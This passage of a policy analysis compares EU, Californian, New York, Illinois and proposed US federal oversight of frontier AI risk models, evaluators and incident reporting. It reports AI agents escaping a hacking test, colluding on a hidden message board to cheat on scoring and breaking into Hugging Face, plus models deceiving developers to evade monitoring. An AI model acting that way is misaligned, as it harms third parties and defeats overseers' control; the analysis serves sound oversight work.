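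The developer does most of the remaining work. It writes scenarios for each risk, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the four fixed risks, it must define *tiers*, which are measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for error. The developer chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, and must justify them.

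The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". If one company rates an ability "moderate" and another rates the same ability "high", the AI Office can't tell from the labels whether they disagree about the danger or only about what the words mean.

The Code sets stricter requirements for evidence. Before release, the company must send the AI Office a report with all the relevant test results and at least five examples of what the model did in each test, chosen at random so that the company can't send only the reassuring ones. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that passed the process or the company fails to appoint qualified evaluators.

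### How six mandatory risks became four

The list of mandatory risks got shorter between the first draft and the final Code.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
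| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | An example to draw on |

The first draft only allowed companies to consider other risks, but the final Code requires them to look for such risks.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stopped listing automated AI research as a separate risk. The final Code still covers models that create or improve other models, but a company needs tiers only for loss of control as a whole, so it can comply without setting a specific limit for automated research.

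Discrimination moved further, from a risk that every signatory had to assess to one that a signatory could exclude after considering it. The chairs described the second draft as an attempt to compromise between companies, civil society and others, and didn't attribute changes in the list to anyone. They said that in choosing the risks they preferred ones that international bodies already recognised, that a developer could assess by itself, and that somebody had shown how to test.

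Discrimination met those criteria at the time, but the final Code requires a risk to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. An old, cheap model that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as a new one, and the outcome depends heavily on how the employer uses it. These are reasonable grounds for moving the risk, although the Code doesn't give them as the reason.

Critics suspect lobbying. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that big technology companies had weakened the Code. Nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers were US companies, while 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses had more limited access. The US companies argued that the Code was "regulatory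 overreach" that would hold back innovation. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers, which is plausible given about 1,000 participants. The Commission maintained that everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute.

The invitations are evidence that developers had special access, but not that they used it to get discrimination moved. The final list also suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted. Manipulation was still a mandatory risk in July 2025, three months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked, and OpenAI then had to add persuasion back.

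Still, discrimination resembles the risks that developers' own frameworks tend to leave out, because it can arise when a product does what a paying customer wants. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which apply to uses such as hiring, should cover much of it. But the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, according to the law firm WSGR, so until then protection against discrimination depends more on the Code's weaker duty.

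### Buying a second set of risk models

The AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for contractors to help it assess risks itself. Four lots match the Code's fixed risks, and a fifth covers what the Office calls sociotechnical risks. Contractors for each of these five lots are to hold risk-modelling workshops, develop tests, write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing the risk, and monitor new developments. The sixth lot is for software to test AI agents.

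The fifth lot does not match any of the Code's mandatory risks. If this lot includes discrimination, the Office will have its own account of a risk that some developers may have excluded.

| Part of the risk model | Developer's role under the Code | What the AI Office is buying |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Assesses four fixed risks and searches for others | Monitoring of new risks |
| Scenarios | Writes them | Scenarios from the workshops |
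| Evidence | Runs tests and normally brings in outside evaluators | Tests the Office can run itself |
| Estimates and thresholds | Sets them | Risk models and thresholds |
| Check | Reports to the Office | A standard procedure for assessments |

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, is the contractor for the first lot, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Over three years the group will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and test developers' models against them. FAR.AI will also be a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to provoke harmful behaviour from models. The announcement doesn't name the organisation it will work for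 on that lot.

None of these contractors sells a frontier model, but they can still have ties to the companies that do. SaferAI, for example, helped G42 with its safety framework. Few people have the necessary expertise, so banning contractors from working for developers would probably leave the Office with weaker ones. The Office could instead require contractors to disclose their clients and bar them from assessing those clients' models.

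The budget is small. If the lots were equal and all ran for three years, each would get about €500,000 a year, enough for a few specialists. The Office also has to decide how much of its tests to reveal. A developer that knows a test in advance can train its model to do well on it, much as banks could choose their loans to suit a stress test model the Federal Reserve published.

### From a hacking test to an amount of damage

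SaferAI's published method for modelling cyberattacks gives some idea of what the AI Office might receive. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate the damage without AI and then how AI would change each step of the attack.

Suppose one scenario involves criminal gangs that encrypt companies' files and demand a ransom. All the figures below are invented.

| | Without AI | With an AI system of a given ability |
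|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then encrypting the files before anyone reacts | 50% | 60% |
| Successful attacks per year | 120 | 405 |
| Damage per attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $240 million | $810 million |

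Records of past attacks can provide the figures for attacks without AI, but the figures for attacks with AI have to come from expert judgement, because nobody has records of how criminals use an unreleased model. Murray and colleagues take a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, rank its hacking tasks by difficulty, and choose about five across the range. For each one, the experts imagine an AI system that can do that task and all the easier ones but usually fails at anything harder, and they estimate what criminals could achieve with it.

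Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The group discusses the answers and then estimates again. In the example, three experts might first put the chance of getting into the network at 30%, 35% and 60%. The third explains that AI can write a convincing email to every employee in their own language. In the second round the experts answer 40%, 45% and 50%, and the average of 45% goes into the table.

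Once the experts have done this for every chosen task, the AI Office could run a new model through the benchmark and calculate the expected damage without consulting the experts again. It could also see which step of the attack AI helps most, and so where defences would do the most good.

Modest disagreements about the steps can produce very different totals. A more optimistic expert might expect 50 attempts per gang and chances of 40%, 45% and 55%, which gives yearly damage of $495 million. A more pessimistic one might expect 80 attempts and chances of 50%, 55% and 65%, which gives $1.43 billion. A computer therefore repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges to estimate how likely each level of damage is. A regulator could then forbid a release if, say, the chance that AI would add more than $1 billion of damage a year was above 10%.

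When SaferAI's researchers applied the method, seven of their nine scenarios showed more expected damage with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. To produce estimates on a larger scale, they also had language models stand in for the experts. Murray and colleagues report that the language models estimated a lower total risk than people did, and that the gap widened as the test tasks got harder. A regulator who relied on the language models' estimates could therefore underestimate the risk, especially from the most capable AI systems.

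The method also needs a benchmark that the best models haven't mastered, because two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in what they can do. New models soon master such benchmarks, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with its hardest cyber test.

### Where an outside risk model still needs the developer

SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor for how the company releases the system. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the system through the developer's service, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the system and remove its safeguards. In the ransom example, AI adds $570 million of damage a year. If a factor of 0.2 applied to a release to vetted customers only, the added damage would fall to $114 million a year.

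Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they have the weakest evidence for this factor. The best evidence would be developers' logs of attempted misuse. A company also gains a great deal from a low factor, because it could allow a release that would otherwise be delayed. The AI Office can pay someone else to estimate the number of criminals, but to estimate the effect of safeguards it needs the company's data and a way to verify that data.

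Even the damage from cybercrime without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI increased all cybercrime by 1%, the added damage would be $5 billion using the $500 billion estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure, so a limit of $1 billion on added damage would block the model in the first case but not the second. But anyone can see and dispute the choice of figure, because no developer keeps these figures secret.

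### Too little evidence on biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any quantitative threshold. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of cybercrime in 2024, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. The rarity of past attacks limits how high a reasonable estimate of the existing risk can be, but it doesn't show how much risk AI would add.

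Suppose an AI system enabled 10,000 more people to make a dangerous virus. It would add an average of 0.01 attackers if one in a million of those people would try, and one attacker if one in 10,000 would. These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and a laboratory test of the AI system can't show which is right.

This complicates the first lot of the tender, which is supposed to produce thresholds for such weapons. The contractors could still define a threshold by capability, as the developers do in their frameworks, but they would struggle to show that it corresponded to a particular amount of harm. Relying on the developers wouldn't help, because they know no more than anyone else about how many people want to start an epidemic.

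Anterola and colleagues consider the exercise useful anyway because it shows what evidence is missing. A regulator with a budget could pay for some of it, such as trials that compare how well people do a laboratory task with and without AI. For automated AI research, they base their threshold on whether AI progress has sped up beyond its earlier trend, and don't try to estimate harm. This is close to the test in Anthropic's policy.

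### The AI Office's powers and staff

On 2 August 2026, a year after the rules for general-purpose models took effect, the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for failing to answer a request or refusing access. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

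A company with something serious to hide could have a reason to refuse to answer when the fine for refusing is lower than the fine for the underlying breach. The AI Office's other powers reduce that temptation, because the Office could find the evidence elsewhere and fine the company for the breach as well. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

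The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Discussions can fix a problem sooner than a legal case, and engineers may speak more freely when a fine isn't at stake. If a company offers commitments during a later, more formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. But outsiders can't easily judge what the private technical discussions achieve, and Christoph warns that vague assurances would teach developers that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

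More than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, and most of them have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. The FAA office that oversaw only Boeing was about the same size as this unit. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

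### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It left out some companies because it had already been in close discussion with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

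Virkkunen's description covers safeguards, evidence and checks, but not the scenarios or estimates in the companies' risk models. The most advanced developers also received questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing systemic risks, so the requests may have covered more than she described.

The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the investigation. The Office sent its requests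 after finding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a summary of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, which supports the Commission's view that it does. But the Act's obligations apply to companies that put models on the market, so a developer could argue that a model it hasn't released isn't covered. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office would have to rely on whatever companies chose to tell it about their unreleased models, and it has fewer other ways to learn about these than about released ones.

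## California, New York and Illinois: laws built on the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly requires the largest developers to report to the state on risks from models they use internally, whereas lawyers may dispute whether the EU's rules cover unreleased models. In most other ways, California demands less than the EU does. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

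### A promise the state can enforce

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

The legislature wrote its own short list of risks. A "catastrophic risk" is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

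This excludes many risks. Suppose AI helps ransom gangs carry out 5,000 more attacks a year, at $2 million each. The added damage is $10 billion a year, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. The gangs also direct the attacks themselves, so the model isn't acting without human oversight. A developer could leave this risk out of every document it files and still comply with SB 53. It could also leave out manipulation, which every signatory to the EU's code must assess.

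For the risks that remain, SB 53 leaves nearly all the decisions to the developer. The developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds, reducing risks, using outside evaluators and protecting its models from theft. The law doesn't specify where any threshold should be or which tests the company should run. As Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, it also sets no minimum standard for the framework.

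The law makes the framework binding. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test report it had promised in its framework, it broke only its own commitment. A large developer that did the same today would break the law twice, by failing to publish a report on the new model and by failing to follow its framework. The state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation.

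| What the developer does | Does SB 53 provide for a penalty? |
|---|---|
| Breaks a promise in its framework | Yes |
| Weakens the promise first, and publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | No |
| Sets a threshold so high that no model will reach it | No |
| Makes a materially misleading statement about a catastrophic risk | Yes, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith |
| Releases a model after honestly reporting that it could cause a catastrophe | No, unless its framework ruled that out |

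California penalizes companies for breaking their promises, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". SaferAI gave frameworks higher scores for firm promises, but in California those promises also create more legal exposure. That exposure is modest compared with the EU's AI Act, under which a company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion for one breach.

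SB 53 is strongest against a developer that knows about a risk and conceals it. Reassuring the public would be a misleading statement, which the law prohibits. The developer also may not stop employees who handle such risks from taking their evidence to the Attorney General, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on its response. But a company that never studied the risk can plead good faith, and no company has to discuss a risk that falls outside the legal definition.

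### What reaches the emergency office

Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which spends most of its time on wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a secure portal for submitting reports of serious incidents and summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

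The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses and communicates to the office. Each covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the developer's internal use of its models, so the state sees the company's summary of its own analysis. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, question the staff who wrote it or test the model.

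When a developer publishes its framework or a report on a new model, it may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General could presumably obtain that text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

A quarterly report can also arrive too late. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic was internally using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, by 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. A company that filed a summary on 23 February wouldn't owe another until late May, more than six weeks after the announcement.

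SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries from public records requests, and only office staff who need the information may read them. The secrecy is reasonable because a description of a company's security would help a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing what a summary leaves out. Mie and Rudén found the missing pesticide studies by comparing European files with American ones, but nobody outside the emergency office can check these summaries in a similar way.

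Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The California Legislature defined these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. When an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the harm was to computer systems, so a developer in that position could argue that it had nothing to report.

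### What a good summary would contain

SB 53 leaves the contents of the internal-use summary largely to the developer, so Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to what the summary should contain. It covers two dangers, a model that acts against its developer's wishes and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, they recommend that the developer present evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

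Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 200,000 programming tasks a week. Evidence on *means* would show whether the model can hide a flaw from the people and software that review its code. To examine *motive*, the company gives the model apparent chances to misbehave unobserved, and finds that it misbehaves in one of every 10,000. For *opportunity*, the company reports that its monitoring covers 95% of tasks, and lists the systems the agents can change.

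If the model behaves at work as it does in the tests, it will misbehave about 20 times a week, and about one of those cases will escape monitoring. An official who reads this can ask what the unmonitored agents have access to and why the company doesn't monitor the remaining 5%. SB 53 doesn't clearly rule out a summary that only rates the risk from internal use "low", which would give the official no details to question.

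A company's argument that its model lacks ability weakens with each new version. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when somebody regularly tries to defeat the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

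They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and, if the company leaves out a recommended type of evidence, to explain why that evidence would be uninformative. They give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which skipped some sabotage tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 and explained that the model was not capable enough to make them necessary. Explaining this kind of omission takes little effort and lets officials or the public challenge the reason. If Syngenta had explained why it left out its abamectin study, European regulators could have disputed the reason.

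Delaney and colleagues' guide lets a company defend internal use of its model by arguing that the model adds little danger compared with AI that is already public, but many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. The guide also draws many of its recommendations from Anthropic's published risk reports, so a state that used it as a template would still be adopting part of a developer's view of what matters. It does go further than current industry practice on threats from employees.

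### A second reader in New York, an auditor in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text as SB 53, including the clause on internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues. A developer can therefore send both states much the same material. Regulators in one state may notice something the other's missed, but neither state gets another risk model to compare with the developer's.

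Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether the developer complies with the law. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and applied its safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, much of which California officials have to take on trust.

Whether the audit can reveal a risk the framework omits depends on what the auditor compares the framework with. Suppose a developer's framework covers biological weapons and loss of control but not cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. If the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes such attacks, the auditor can find the gap by comparing the framework with that definition.

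Suppose the framework covers every item in the definition, but its only scenario for loss of control is a model that copies itself to an outside computer. Nobody at the company has considered a model that stays where it is and sabotages the training of its successor. The auditor finds that the company ran every test for escape, recorded the results and acted on them, so the company passes the audit. The auditor has even less reason to look for a risk outside the definition, such as a chatbot that makes its users dependent on it.

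The auditor could still come across the missing scenario, perhaps in a memo from an engineer whose concerns the company didn't act on. But somebody hired to check compliance has little reason to pursue it. In the closest precedent, auditors of online platforms in the EU seldom objected to how their clients had assessed systemic risks, although the law required them to examine those assessments. An audit limited to compliance will probably find even fewer missing risks.

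### The case for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, recommended the approach behind SB 53. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

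Developers' expertise is a strong reason to rely on them for evidence about a particular model. It is a weaker reason to let them choose the scenarios and thresholds, because SaferAI built its cyberattack scenarios without a developer's files and the EU is buying more scenarios from outsiders. The state can also hire some of the expertise it lacks, though it has to compete with the companies it regulates. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

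A second argument is that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. The mortgage model that OFHEO left unchanged while lending deteriorated is a good example of the problem. Another is SB 53's definition of a critical incident, one of the law's few rigid parts, which looked out of date within a year.

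Regular reviews are the usual way to keep rules from going stale, but SB 53 requires them for only part of the law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. These definitions may need updating because a developer that learns to train a powerful model with less computing power could fall below the law's computing threshold. The yearly review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which lists the dangers the law addresses.

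Singer and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. It has already made developers publish frameworks that critics can compare, and from 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. But disclosure mostly produces evidence about risks that companies have chosen, or been told, to examine. If no company studies how its chatbot affects lonely users, for example, the reports required by SB 53 won't provide evidence about those effects.

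The greatest weakness of California's "trust but verify" approach is that the state has had few means to verify. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, describes the requirements as largely about public reporting. Singer and colleagues themselves regard SB 53 as a first step, and want California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Newsom had begun work on a next step by the time their report appeared in November.

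### California reconsiders

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped that summer, he revived parts of the bill, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm.

Newsom first signed two laws on outside reviewers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which review AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. These audits assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they have the same gap as the Illinois audit. A verification organisation could examine more, because SB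 813 concerns the safety of the model itself.

Neither law required frontier developers to submit to a check. OpenAI supported both, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

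On 18 September the governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told state officials to get both laws working during 2027 and to advise him by mid-November on making verification compulsory. He asked whether verifiers should work inside the companies' laboratories, and whether they should check the frameworks and risk assessments that developers file. He also wanted the definition of critical incidents widened to include the recent escapes. The order would let verification organisations decide which standards were adequate for verification.

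Two months later, on 18 November, the governor's office published advice that went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and use. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

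If lawmakers adopt this cap, California will no longer depend on each developer to decide how much danger is acceptable. The cap would also cover automated AI research, a risk that threatens the companies' business. For that risk, Anthropic has narrowed its own promise to delay.

A state that sets standards still needs a risk model to base them on. It could employ people to build one, or buy one as the EU is doing. The cheapest option would be to combine the best parts of the developers' existing frameworks. By SaferAI's scoring, the result would score about three times as high as the typical developer's framework. But it would still lack a serious search for risks that nobody has yet identified, because none of the existing frameworks has one.

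The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article also quotes much praise that the governor's office collected. Some of it came from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI and so has an interest in the subject.

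### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that would have suspended such laws for three years.

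Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave most of the risk modelling to groups outside the government. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the AI models, and the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would probably keep writing many of their own thresholds. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations for evidence, but a company would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would have to decide how much risk was too much.

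The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would give the government the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the government would set the safety standards. However, the regulator could require a company to "specify" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and then keep to them, so the company might still choose the initial limits for that risk.

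## Outside evaluators and government institutes: independent tests, and whose threat models

All three bills in Congress rely on outside evaluators to test developers' models. Non-profits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already do this work. But an evaluator can run a test independently and still cover only the scenarios the developer chose.

Suppose a developer asks an outside laboratory whether its model helps amateurs break into a company network. The laboratory builds the network, recruits 60 amateurs, gives half of them the model, and publishes whatever it finds without the developer's involvement. The laboratory still learns nothing about expert attackers, users who come to depend on the chatbot, or what the model does inside the developer's offices, because the developer didn't ask about them.

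The industry mostly describes outside evaluation as a check on its own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which developers set up, says that developers' internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and that third parties can confirm or supplement those assessments. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Evaluators who work this way supply evidence and help check the developer's claims, but the developer still decides which risks and scenarios to consider.

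Lawmakers can make the scope too narrow as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, citing a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change employers' behavior much.

### Who chooses the risks, and who can refuse

| | AISI (UK) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | METR |
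|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the risks? | The institute | The centre, within government policy | METR, or METR and the developer together |
| Who grants access to unreleased models? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The UK government | The US government | Not the developers, though they provide free use of their models |
| Who may publish? | The institute, which keeps some results private | The US government | METR, sometimes after the developer has redacted the report |

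AISI comes closest to having its own threat models. It designed the simulated networks that OpenAI's models broke into, so it decided what an attack would look like. But it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test those models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand unreleased models when setting it up.

An evaluator needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", and METR's reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. Outsiders therefore depend most on the developer's goodwill when they want to test the strongest models, because the leading companies don't offer those for download.

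METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its assessments, but other private evaluators work for paying clients. Readers often can't tell how independent an evaluator was. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it reviewed left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was gathering evidence about cyber risk by testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped the test and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to know what the models were capable of.

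OpenAI had already listed dangers of this kind in its frameworks, which covered both cyberattacks and loss of control. But a regulator would have needed a written scenario, not just the names of two risk areas, to see that OpenAI's own hacking tests could turn into an attack on another company.

Outside testing before release was unlikely to fill the gap. In partnership with OpenAI, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before agents running on that model took part in the attack. But most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and outsiders usually test models that a developer plans to sell. The scenario wasn't obvious to outsiders either, and one investigator titled her account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

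OpenAI had internal warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

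This resembles what happened at the FAA, where separate groups each received fragments of information about MCAS. OpenAI says it had never properly studied the risk but had not hidden it. Acting on the risk also disrupted the company's work. After the incident, OpenAI shut away the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs. A company might prefer not to look for a problem that would cause such disruption, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone chose not to look. An outsider would need to see the company's internal messages from May and June to rule that out.

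### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days at its offices in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and, in unusual detail, the terms on which they worked.

OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

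The investigators read roughly 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

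During the two-day visit originally planned, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A regulator that receives data from a company could use the same kind of check if it also gets a second set of data to compare.

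| Within the agreed scope | Outside it, or unavailable |
|---|---|
| Agents' actions and reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July | Agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| Whether agents cooperated and concealed what they did | Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern |
| Whether the test encouraged the behaviour | How the behaviour arose in training |
| Interviews with OpenAI's researchers | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate |
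| Records that OpenAI supplied | The main model itself, and direct access to OpenAI's data systems |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either. But under the agreement, the investigators could not examine why the company had not anticipated the attack, which is the question that matters most to a regulator. Only OpenAI has published an answer to it.

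The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. They gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. METR warns that the agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

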